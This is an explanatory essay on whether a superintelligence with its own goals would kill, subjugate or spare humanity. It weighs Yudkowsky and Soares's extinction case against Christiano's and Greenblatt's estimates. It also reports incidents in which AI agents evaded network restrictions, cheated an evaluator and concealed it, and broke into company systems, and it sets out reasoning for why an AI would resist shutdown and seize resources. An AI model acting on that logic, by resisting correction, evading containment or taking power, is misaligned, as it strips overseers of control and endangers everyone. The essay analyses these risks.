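# What a superintelligence with its own goals would mean for humanity, and whether people could resist it

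## The question and the range of possible outcomes

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans, and the best human organisations, at nearly all cognitive work, from research and engineering to planning and persuasion. Nobody had built one by late 2026. The worry that people might be unable to govern such a machine goes back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener in the early decades of computing, and there is now a large literature on it in philosophy, computer science and international relations. Most of that literature is about how to build an AI that does what people want. A smaller part is about what would happen if the builders failed and people had to live with, bargain with or fight a superintelligence pursuing aims that nobody gave it. Writers disagree about whether the superintelligence could win and whether anyone would survive.

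### What the terms mean

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposes a demanding standard for the word "far" in the definition. A superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in a whole research field, who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It would do so in perhaps a tenth of the time and across virtually all domains. A program such as AlphaGo, which is superhuman only at the board game Go, would therefore not qualify.

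Genewein and colleagues say that a single superintelligence could consist of millions of running copies. Much of its strength would come from being software. Anyone with access could copy it along with its memories, pause it, restore it from a backup, move it to another computer or speed it up with better hardware, and its copies could soon share what each had learned. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power, investment in hardware grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times more efficient. Together, rounded down, these increase effective computing power tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, so for every copy of an AI that can run today, there could be more copies than there are people. They treat this as an extrapolation that may break down. They also stress that a superintelligence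 would not be omniscient or omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation would still limit it.

An AI has independent goals when it pursues aims that neither its makers nor its users intended. This can happen because developers don't write a modern AI's aims into it directly. They reward behaviour, and the AI may learn an aim they did not intend. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot; when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An AI is misaligned when its independent goals conflict with what its makers or users want. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) stresses that a badly specified objective is enough to cause this conflict, even if the AI has no malice or consciousness.

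Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible. An AI that causes this is called a rogue AI. Takeover is a stronger condition, in which AI systems gain effectively all power over the world against humans' will. A rogue AI that kept running on rented servers and paid for them by fraud would be out of control but would not have taken over.

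To take control from humanity, a rogue AI would probably need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could defeat all opposition combined. Writers on international politics have mostly worried that a state might gain such a lead by building superintelligence first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that if the superintelligence escaped human control, the AI itself could become dominant. They also record doubts that any such lead is possible or would last. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and other analysts think that espionage would soon eliminate the leader's advantage. Both doubts are about rivalry between states. Fearon's argument still applies to a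 rogue AI, provided that people remain in charge of the countermeasures. The espionage argument is weaker in that case, because a rival that stole a copy of a misaligned superintelligence would have the same problem controlling it.

### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

An AI's independent goals might be quite harmless in themselves, and it is fair to ask why anyone should expect a conflict at all. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave what has become the standard answer. Take an AI whose only aim is that the world should contain as many paperclips as possible. It attaches no value to its own survival. But if it predicts that there will be fewer paperclips once someone switches it off, it has a reason to prevent that. It has a similar reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, since an AI that no longer cared about paperclips would make fewer of them, and a reason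 to collect energy, materials and computers. Nothing in this depends on paperclips. Let G be any goal. The AI has a reason to avoid shutdown whenever

P(G is achieved | the AI keeps running) > P(G is achieved | someone switches it off),

and that inequality holds for proving theorems, curing diseases and most other things one might want done. This is instrumental convergence. In the version that Bostrom (2012), in *The superintelligent will*, defends, sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because they have instrumental reasons to do so. Bostrom pairs it with a second thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, nobody can count on a very clever AI to arrive at decent aims through cleverness alone. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made both ideas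 widely known.

The argument establishes a tendency, but its strength is open to dispute. Omohundro describes the drives as present "unless explicitly counteracted", and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an AI could be highly capable without trying to gain power or to stop people from interfering with it. The inequality fails for some goals, such as finishing one small job and then stopping. An AI with a reason to gather resources can also have stronger reasons not to, for example if it would lose more than it gained by fighting over them. Still, the argument does seem to establish a lasting conflict of interest between people and an AI with open-ended goals, because people control the off switch and use land and energy that the AI could put to other purposes.

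### Two questions and six outcomes

If a superintelligence's goals conflict with human interests, whether it could defeat human opposition is a separate question from what it would do with people if it did. Discussions of AI risk often conflate the two. The first depends on what the AI can do, what it still needs from people, and how well they organise against it. The second depends on what the AI values and whether living people are of any use to it. Someone could be certain that a superintelligence would win and still expect most people to survive, or believe that it would kill everyone if it won but think it unlikely to win.

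The possible outcomes form a scale, ordered by how much say people keep over their own future.

1. Everyone dies: no human being is left alive anywhere, in a bunker, on a submarine or on a remote island.
2. A small remnant is kept: the AI maintains a few thousand people in a reserve, roughly as zoos maintain a species that has lost its habitat.
3. Most people live under subjugation: the AI decides where they live and what work they do, and it punishes those who refuse.
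4. People live well without power: they have food, medicine and free time, but no vote, strike or revolt of theirs can alter the course that the AI has set.
5. People and AIs share power by trade or law: contracts, property rights or treaties bind both sides, and neither can simply overrule the other.
6. People keep or regain control: they shut the AI down or confine it, perhaps after terrible losses, and go on deciding what happens next.

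An AI takeover could end in any of the first four outcomes, so "the AI would win" and "everyone would die" are different claims. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive but can never again decide humanity's future. It covers a surviving remnant, subjugation and a comfortable life without power, if these can't be reversed. The outcomes are not ranked by happiness. Plenty of people would prefer a comfortable life without power to a human victory in which billions died, and some might think a sufficiently cruel subjugation worse than extinction.

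Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that people are scattered across the globe in very different circumstances and that some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Evidence for an early step in the argument, such as that an AI could cause a global catastrophe, does not automatically support the later steps. They also distinguish extinction from irreversible collapse, in which humans may survive but have permanently lost the capacity to restore a viable civilisation. This outcome does not fit neatly on the scale. It resembles the remnant, except that nobody is looking after the survivors.

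The two questions affect each other. An AI that was unsure of winning would have more reason to offer terms, and shared power is most likely where neither side can be confident of beating the other. People would also presumably fight harder if they expected to die after a defeat than if they expected to live comfortably.

### What people mean by "doom"

People often call the bad end of this scale "doom", and p(doom) is shorthand for a person's best guess at the probability that AI causes it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from September 2026, lists some well-known guesses. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the figure at 99.99%. Elon Musk has put it at around 20%, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome.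 Yann LeCun, another pioneer and a prominent sceptic, gives no number but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

These people may not be estimating the same thing. Axios notes that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Suppose Anna thinks that a takeover has a probability of 40% and that one takeover in ten would end in extinction. Ben thinks that a takeover has a probability of only 8% but would certainly kill everyone. If doom means extinction, Anna's figure is 4%, half of Ben's 8%. If doom means that people lose power for good, Ben's figure is still 8%, but Anna's is 40%, five times as high.

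Many estimates also cover people using AI to make weapons, which doesn't require the AI to have its own goals. Some estimates are about the next decade, and others have no end date. It is also hard to infer from an overall p(doom) what would follow if a misaligned superintelligence did exist. Someone who gives 15% may think such a machine is unlikely to be built but would almost certainly win if it were. Hinton has said that anybody who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess".

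The dispute is about more than vocabulary. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract the arguments about AI risk that guests had made on the Lex Fridman podcast. It compared optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and classified the conclusions as incompatible in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. The differences came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about causes. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace, including personal AI assistants that block manipulation the way filters block spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to hold a lasting lead. Yampolskiy thinks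 people could not recover from a failure.

This evidence comes from one podcast, and the speakers' stated reasons may not be their real ones. But Koçak and colleagues also found that speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, so a listener who hears two estimates of the probability of doom often can't tell which outcome either speaker meant.

### Where things stood in late 2026

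The 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the science with advisers from more than thirty countries and international bodies, concluded that the AI systems of the time could not bring about loss of control. Axios cited that conclusion as recently as September, adding that AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions and resisting shutdown. But the report's evidence dates from before December 2025, and AI has become more capable since then. Genewein and colleagues list several achievements from 2026, including AI systems that translated a half-million-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks, and AI systems that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux operating system on their own.

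Between May and July 2026, AI agents undergoing cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief released in September by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of forty experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and also chaired the Safety Report, said in the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), that researchers had long warned that three conditions together could lead to loss of control: the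 AI has a misaligned goal, it is able enough to act on that goal, and nothing around it prevents it from doing so. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

Whether this overturns the earlier judgement again depends on how loss of control is defined. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines it as any situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Safety Report's definition is stricter, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The agents at OpenAI arguably met the panel's definition for a few weeks, but they did not meet the Safety Report's, because people stopped them. The panel does not estimate the probability or timing of anything more severe, and it warns that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

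Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject the panel's framing. They see a failure of corporate oversight, for which liability is a tried remedy, and they think talk of uncontrollable AI makes a company's misconduct look like a technical mystery. The panel partly agrees, since it names the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson. Better security might well have contained these agents. A superintelligence would be harder to contain because it would by definition be better at finding security holes than the people whose job is to close them.

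## The view that no one would be left alive

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the first of the six outcomes, in which no human survives. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has worked on the control of superintelligence for two decades, and Soares is its president. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the term "extinction doctrine" for the wider camp they belong to, which includes anyone who thinks that people would lose control of a superintelligence and then either die out or lose power for good.

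Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people would lose any fight with the AI. Even if they are right, and the AI could do what it likes with the planet, it would still need a reason to do something that kills everyone.

### Three routes to extinction

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, asks why an AI completely indifferent to people would destroy them. MIRI's position statement, *The Problem*, gives three reasons: the AI would want the resources that people use, it would want to prevent competition, and its industry would wreck people's habitat.

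The best-known version of the resource argument is Yudkowsky's remark that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Taken literally, this refers to the least important resource, human bodies. All living people weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a ten-trillionth of the Earth's mass, and turning their bodies into something more useful might take molecular engineering that never becomes practical. The resources people need to survive matter much more. MIRI lists air, sunlight, water and food, all of which are matter or energy that an AI could use for other purposes.

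Soares adds that an AI could use the energy stored in living things. He recalls, with a warning that he has not checked the sum for years, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a square metre of sunlight for a day. If so, burning every forest and field on Earth would gain the AI only about ten days of the sunlight that falls on the same ground. An indifferent AI would still have reason to burn them, because they hold more energy than it takes to collect. Even a short head start has some value, because the expansion of the universe is carrying galaxies permanently out of reach, and an AI that sets out sooner can reach more of them.

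An AI with no use for anyone's land or air might still want everyone dead, because people who had just built one superintelligence could build another. Humanity alone might be no threat to the AI, but a second superintelligence with different goals could be. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than watching everyone closely enough to stop each attempt, since people would do their best to evade the surveillance.

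This is the weakest of the three arguments for extinction in particular. Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-term consequences of AI, replied to Soares that even several superintelligent police AIs for every living person would take few resources compared with feeding those people. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that killing most people might be the easiest way for a fairly weak AI to win a conflict, but that a powerful one could make itself almost perfectly safe from them for less than a trillionth of its resources. It could also confiscate the data centres and chip factories and leave people alive. So the fear of a rival gives an AI a strong reason to disempower humanity, but a strong reason to kill everyone only while its own position is insecure. At that stage it may still depend on people to run its power stations.

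Industrial expansion could kill everyone even if the AI wanted nothing from people and had nothing to fear from them. MIRI describes an AI that thinks at superhuman speed and builds machines that build more machines, until their waste products and heat make the Earth uninhabitable, possibly within a few months. In the book's story of such an expansion, as The Spectator retells it, an AI called Sable covers so much of the sky with solar cells that crops fail, its fusion generators copy themselves every hour, and the oceans boil.

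The underlying physics is plausible. People use about 20 terawatts of power, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, about 6,000 times as much. After thirteen doublings (2¹³ ≈ 8,000), human power use would release more heat than the Earth absorbs from the Sun. The heat that a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so to shed twice as much heat, the Earth's absolute temperature would have to rise by about 19% (2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19). That is a warming of around 50°C, and farming would collapse long before the Earth got that hot. The extra heat would have to come from fusion, fission or power beamed down from space, since solar panels on the ground mostly use energy that the Earth would have absorbed anyway.

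The speed is more doubtful. To fit thirteen doublings into four months, industry would have to double about every nine days.

Christiano rejects much of Soares's case, but he considers this danger both more important and more plausible than a scheme to capture the Sun's output. He doubts that an AI would gain much by letting it happen. He guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would delay the AI by about a month, which would hardly change what it could eventually reach. The delay matters far more if several AIs are fighting over the same resources, because a few days could then decide which one gets the larger share. He therefore thinks conflict among AIs is the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

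None of this requires the AI to hate anyone. MIRI compares people to crabgrass on a construction site, which builders remove without any feelings about it. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares them to orangutans. Most people would like orangutans to thrive in the wild, yet people keep destroying their forests for the land. This comparison is in one way more worrying, because it shows that a species can lose its habitat even to creatures that mildly like it. But orangutans still exist, partly because some people care about them a great deal.

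### Why it would not simply leave

Space contains vastly more matter and energy than Earth, so people often suggest that a superintelligence would go there. In a follow-up to Yudkowsky's interview on the podcast Bankless (*Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*), a host asked why an AI couldn't just "blast off of the Earth and go somewhere more interesting".

Soares answers that an AI could expand into space without leaving Earth, because software can run in many places at once. It could mine the asteroids and still mine the Earth. It would also start here, and before it could do much in space it would need rockets, power stations and factories. The nearest materials for those are on Earth.

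Moving its industry off the Earth might not save anyone either. The richest source of energy in the solar system is the Sun, and an AI that wanted as much of it as possible could surround the Sun with collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. The Earth would then freeze, even if no machine ever touched it. The obvious reply is that the AI could leave a small gap for the light to pass through. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, works out what the gap would cost. Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius is the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, and the Earth blocks a disc of its own radius, R. The share that it intercepts is

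πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ (6.4 × 10⁶ m / 3.0 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. Yudkowsky applies the same fraction to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury-goods group LVMH, and gets $77.18. If you ask Arnault for $77.18, he will not send it.

An AI that does not care about people would refuse even a tiny favour, because it would get nothing in return and leaving the gap would give it slightly less energy for everything it does want. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Handing out money at random would not help either, because Arnault could make only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77 before he ran out, and there are far more than 2.2 billion things he could spend $77 on.

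Yudkowsky also calculates how much energy people would need. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, though the true requirement would be higher because growing food wastes a great deal of energy. An AI that wanted people to live could therefore supply this energy even in a much smaller solar system, and the size of the solar system would make no difference if the AI didn't want them to live.

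### Rich people do spend trifles

Readers of Yudkowsky soon noticed that Arnault is an awkward example, because he has given roughly $100 million to charity, more than a million times the sum in question. Anyone who reasoned from his wealth that he would give something to the less fortunate would have been right.

Yudkowsky's point is narrower than the example suggests. An earlier version made this explicit by using Bill Gates, who gives away a great deal of money, but to causes he has chosen and not to you. One reader extended this with an imaginary speech in which a future AI asks why humans have a better claim on its charity than the many generations of AI models that came after them, or the hominids who invented fire.

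Other readers thought that humans have a better claim, because they already exist, they built the AI, and they would be asking it to leave them something they already have, which is easier to grant than a gift. Arnault may not send $77 to a stranger, but he would probably pay $77 to prevent the extinction of a harmless alien species. Governments similarly ban mining and building in many national parks, even where both would be profitable. The Earth makes up about 0.2% of the mass of the planets, a smaller share than national parks take up of the Earth's land.

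These are good counterexamples to the idea that the powerful never bother with small favours. But in each case someone pays for something they value, which is what Yudkowsky says it takes. The examples show that creatures with many different wishes and a lot of money often spare things, but they leave open whether an AI would have a wish that would lead it to spare people.

People also protect some species more readily than others. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts the panda, which has many defenders, with the giant earwig, which has hardly any. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people with enough technology might well alter what they preserved, for instance by changing the parasitic insects whose larvae eat their hosts alive. An AI inclined towards conservation might make comparable changes to human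 beings.

### Whether it would want all the sunlight

One objection is that a superintelligence might settle for a few gigawatts, as many people stop working once they have enough money, and so nobody would need to ask it to spare anything for humans. Yudkowsky first replies that if an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would count it as a failure and build another. Even a dozen such undemanding AIs would not protect the Earth from one that wanted everything.

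He also thinks that companies train AIs to be relentless, because relentless AIs solve hard problems. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program and retrieve a secret text, but a fault in the test kept the program from starting. The model searched the network, found a second fault that let it start the program itself, and made the program print the text. This shows impressive persistence, but it is weaker evidence that an AI would always want more, because the task had a definite end and the model had no use for anything beyond that.

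Yudkowsky expects that if training leaves an AI with a hundred separate preferences, at least one will be open-ended, meaning that more energy would always satisfy it a little better. That one preference would be enough to give the AI a reason to want all of the Sun's energy. He and Soares argue in *Can we just make it lazy?* that laziness would not be a reliable safeguard, because a superintelligence that disliked effort might find that the easiest way to get its work done was to build a second one that didn't.

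### What the cows and horses show

Humans dominate the planet and have not killed all the cows, which Soares argues is because they can't yet turn a cow's matter into anything more useful to them than a cow. Several companies are trying to produce beef without the animal, and the number of cows may collapse if they succeed. On this reading, cows are numerous because human technology is limited, and a superintelligence would have fewer such limits.

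Being useful doesn't guarantee a good life either. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss chickens, which are still the most efficient way to make eggs. Farmers who cared mainly about the number of eggs kept hens in wretched conditions because that was cheapest, and breeders have produced meat chickens with breasts so large that some cannot walk. If an AI did need people for something, it might breed and house them in similar ways.

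Yudkowsky and Soares write in *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* that the horse population fell by more than 80% from its peak around 1910, after cars took over most of the work. Some horses remained useful for farming and sport, and people kept others because they loved them. They argue that the population would have fallen further if people could have bought artificial horses that were cheaper, easier to ride and more affectionate than real ones.

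The analogy supports a weaker claim than the book's title makes. Horses did not die out, although an equivalent fall in the human population would be the worst disaster in history. Domestic horses also relied on their owners for food and breeding, and their numbers presumably fell largely because owners bred fewer foals. People feed themselves and have children without an owner's permission. An AI would lose one reason to keep people once they stopped being useful, but it would still need a reason to remove them, or at least to take what they live on. The horses do show that those who survive after losing their usefulness are the ones somebody with power happens to like.

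### The premise that carries the argument

Let s be what the AI gains by not sparing people: the sunlight that would have passed through the gap, the month saved by ruining the climate, and the police AIs it doesn't have to run. Let w be the value it places on human survival, measured in the same units. It spares people only if w > s. The dispute about sunlight is about s, which both sides agree is tiny. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that w is zero, so for their argument any s greater than zero is enough.

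Soares accepts that his essay depends on this. When Christiano and Shulman objected that an AI might care about people slightly, he answered that the essay dealt only with an AI that was "utterly indifferent", and he added a sentence at the top saying so. In the same exchange he called it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something rather like humans, but he would not count it as survival if the AI then replaced people with an improved imitation. He also did not confidently rule out that some people might end up in a small reserve, perhaps because aliens had paid for it. His view therefore leaves some room for survivors, although the book's title does not.

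Yudkowsky and Soares defend the premise mainly by arguing that caring about people in a way that keeps them alive is a very specific preference, and that most preferences that sound close to it would not keep people alive. Suppose an AI loved symmetry. Human bodies are fairly symmetrical, but the AI could rearrange the same atoms into something more symmetrical. They argue that the same is true of an AI that loved truth or beauty, since people are not the most efficient source of either.

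Yudkowsky argues that an AI with a hundred untidy preferences would probably have at least one that was insatiable, but by the same reasoning, having more of these preferences would also make it more likely that one concerned the people who made it. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that has picked up millions or billions of preferences, including a slight one for "free people getting what they want". They doubt that AIs collect preferences so readily, and suspect that doing so is a human quirk. They also think that the AI's other preferences would distort this one, and that many interpretations of it would be bad for people. The AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or it might decide that nematode worms count as people and build a paradise for them. Their "top guess" is that the hope of being spared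 in this way is an illusion, which is much less certain than the title of their book.

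## The view that slight concern could keep people alive

Paul Christiano agrees that an AI with no concern for people could well kill them. He thinks total indifference is much less likely than Soares and Yudkowsky do, partly because very little concern would be enough to spare people. In a 2023 reply to Soares, he guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources.

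Most of that gain is the month or so that the AI saves by not keeping the Earth liveable, and a rough sum shows why a month is worth so little. The expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach over something like ten billion years. An AI that sets out a month late therefore loses about

(1/12 year) / (10¹⁰ years) ≈ 10⁻¹¹

of what it could have reached, a hundredth of a billionth. The sunlight that the Earth needs is negligible on this scale.

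People spend more than a trillionth of their income on things they barely care about. A trillionth of the world's yearly income is about $100, and Christiano points out that humanity would happily spend far more than that on protecting the environment, sparing strangers, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they don't believe in.

Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and Christiano estimates that they would give well over a millionth of their resources to weaker creatures, although evolution did not select for that. He argues that an AI could easily be similar. If one of its many untidy preferences favoured people, training would do little to remove it, because a preference that small would barely hinder the AI. Training may even encourage it, since developers train AIs to imitate human writing and reward them for treating people kindly. Christiano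 could imagine someone arguing the chance of slight concern down to 50%, but not to 10%. He guessed that a takeover would have about an even chance of killing billions of people.

Soares granted that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on giving existing people what they want, in precisely the right way, they might well have an enjoyable future. He doubted it would find the right way. People's wishes are not very consistent, so an AI could lead them through a series of changes, each of which they welcomed, to a state they would have rejected at the start. Christiano replied that someone trying to help a weaker species would notice if it hated the help, and would try something else. This doesn't fully answer Soares, because the people in his scenario never object. The exchange moved Soares somewhat towards thinking that a misaligned AI might keep people and warp them rather than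 kill them.

### Greenblatt's estimate

Any estimate of the death toll has to specify whether people an AI has drastically altered count as dead. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) counts people as dead if an AI changes them without their informed consent, either in a way they would consider as bad as death or in a way that turns them into someone extremely different. By this definition, an AI that rewired everyone's brain to approve of it would have killed everyone. Uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as software, also counts as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection.

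Extinction means that every human is dead in this sense within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. It doesn't count if people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something inhuman. Subjugated people count as survivors, though Greenblatt notes that some such outcomes could be as bad as death or worse. He also doesn't count it as a takeover if the AI acquires its power by paying people for it and largely keeps its side of the deals.

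Greenblatt considers three ways in which a takeover could kill people. The most important is industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive fails to save most of them:

0.85 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.68.

He then allows a 30% chance of a much stronger motive that would make the AI give up more than a thousandth of its resources. That would overcome most obstacles, so he lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%, and the product rises to 0.72. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly, which raises his estimate to about 75%. In the other 25% of takeovers, industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity. He puts extinction from this cause at 15%, and in the remaining 10% most people die but some survive.

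People who survived because of an AI's slight concern could still live in grim conditions. Greenblatt thinks that an AI with very little concern might boil the oceans and keep people in shelters, because preserving the Earth takes more resources than preserving its inhabitants. Uploading everyone might take even fewer, perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources.

The AI might also want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans are so prominent in an AI's training that it could end up with strong and strange preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks an AI would probably settle on less specific preferences after reflection, and puts the chance that preferences like these cause extinction at 4%.

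Finally, people could die in the takeover itself. Like Christiano, Greenblatt thinks a weaker AI has more reason to kill, and he adds that failed takeover attempts by other AIs could kill many people. But an AI that still needed human allies would have a reason to hold back. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, Greenblatt expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.

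The three chances of extinction add up to

0.15 + 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.24,

which he rounds to 25%. Strictly, the causes overlap and the 5% applies only where industry has not already killed everyone, so the total should be nearer 23%, but the guesses are too rough for this to matter. In the 75% of takeovers without extinction, he expects about 35% of people to die. He doesn't derive that figure, but his other guesses imply something close to it. Outside the extinction cases they have industry killing about 16% of people on average and the takeover about 21%, and 1 − 0.84 × 0.79 ≈ 0.34. Expected deaths are then

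0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51,

or about half of everyone alive.

These figures all assume that AIs have already taken over. Someone who accepted them but gave takeover a 10% chance would put the chance of human extinction from takeover at 2.5%, and their own chance of dying from it at about 5%. Greenblatt would still find a takeover unacceptable if fewer people died, because he thinks the survivors would be powerless and the long-run future much worse.

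He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. The answer depends heavily on the 85% chance that an AI would care even a little. One reader who commented on the notes put that chance at no more than 10% to 15%. If it were 12%, and the chance that slight concern is enough stayed at 80%, slight concern would save most people in only about one takeover in ten.

### Who would care, and who would pay

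Greenblatt gives two possible sources for the motive. The AI might have picked up some concern for people in training, as Christiano argues, or someone other than the people under threat might reward it for keeping them alive. For example, the AI might meet aliens in space millions of years later who would give it something in exchange for living humans.

They might also be beings that the AI never meets. Acausal trade is a bargain between agents who cannot communicate, so each acts on a prediction of what the other will do. Suppose a distant civilisation kept control of its own AI and hates the thought of other species dying out. It is too far away to ever exchange signals with Earth, but its members can work out that some AIs elsewhere have escaped control, and that some of these want paperclips and would spare their makers if this led to more of them being made. So the civilisation makes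 paperclips, but only because it predicts that such AIs will spare their makers in return. An AI on Earth that wants paperclips and can predict this has a reason to spare people, since AIs that keep the bargain get a universe with more paperclips in it.

Christiano suggests a variant that relies less on abstract reasoning. People who kept control of their AI could simulate other AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward the ones that behave kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether its own victory was real might spare people as a precaution.

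Soares objects that an AI would spare us only if someone gave it goods it values in return, and that nobody is likely to do this for humans in particular. A generous civilisation could use those goods to help countless other species and projects instead. He considers it plausible that aliens might one day buy stored scans of human brains, but most people would say that those humans had died before the sale. Some physicists think that history splits into many branches. If they are right, people in branches where humanity kept control of AI might want to rescue people in the others, but there might be too few such branches for them to offer much.

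Greenblatt answers that keeping people alive would take so few resources that it would be enough for a tiny fraction of all civilisations to spend a modest share of their wealth on it. He also thinks it would be surprising if the civilisation offering the AI the most wanted to do something to people that they would find as bad as death. This is a fair reply to the worry about resources, but it doesn't show that any civilisation would make the offer, and nobody has evidence about how often distant civilisations are generous. The bargain requires a benefactor that wants living people rather than scans, and an AI that cares about distant events and acts on this kind of reasoning. The AI also has to do that reasoning before its factories have made the Earth uninhabitable.

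The point matters because Greenblatt relies on payment more than on kindness. In later discussion of his notes, he gave a 35% chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend a ten-billionth of its resources on keeping people alive, and a 75% chance that trade would give it a reason to. If these were independent, the chance of at least one motive would be

1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 0.84,

almost exactly his original 85%. But the 75% assumes that the AI cares about such trades and that nobody pays more for some other outcome, so the combined figure should be lower. Without any payment, 35% is all that remains. Greenblatt had also become a little more pessimistic by then, and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%.

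### When slight concern is not enough

An AI could care about people a little and still let them die, for example because it was impatient. If it valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of what it wanted by about 0.4%, roughly four million times a billionth. A trace of concern would not outweigh that loss. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would probably be more willing to accept a deal and less interested in taking over, since much of what they gained would lose its value before they could enjoy it.

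Races between AIs, Christiano's main worry, are a more serious problem, because an AI that stops to build shelters may lose most of the solar system to its rivals. Competition might also eliminate AIs that care about people, since their concern could slow them down. Greenblatt doubts this, because an AI with a long view could compete as ruthlessly as the rest and act on its concern after the race. But people might not survive the race unless the AIs agreed to slow down before the oceans boiled.

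An AI that cared slightly about people might also never get round to keeping them alive. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities, even those that need few resources, because each takes some attention and organising. For example, most people would pay a penny to save a rare beetle, but hardly anyone has arranged to. Greenblatt thinks an AI running a vast industrial expansion might find it easier to act on small priorities, and considers this kind of neglect plausible but unlikely.

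Slight concern also offers little protection against the other two causes of death. If killing a billion people made an AI noticeably more likely to win, it would need to care about them a great deal to refrain.

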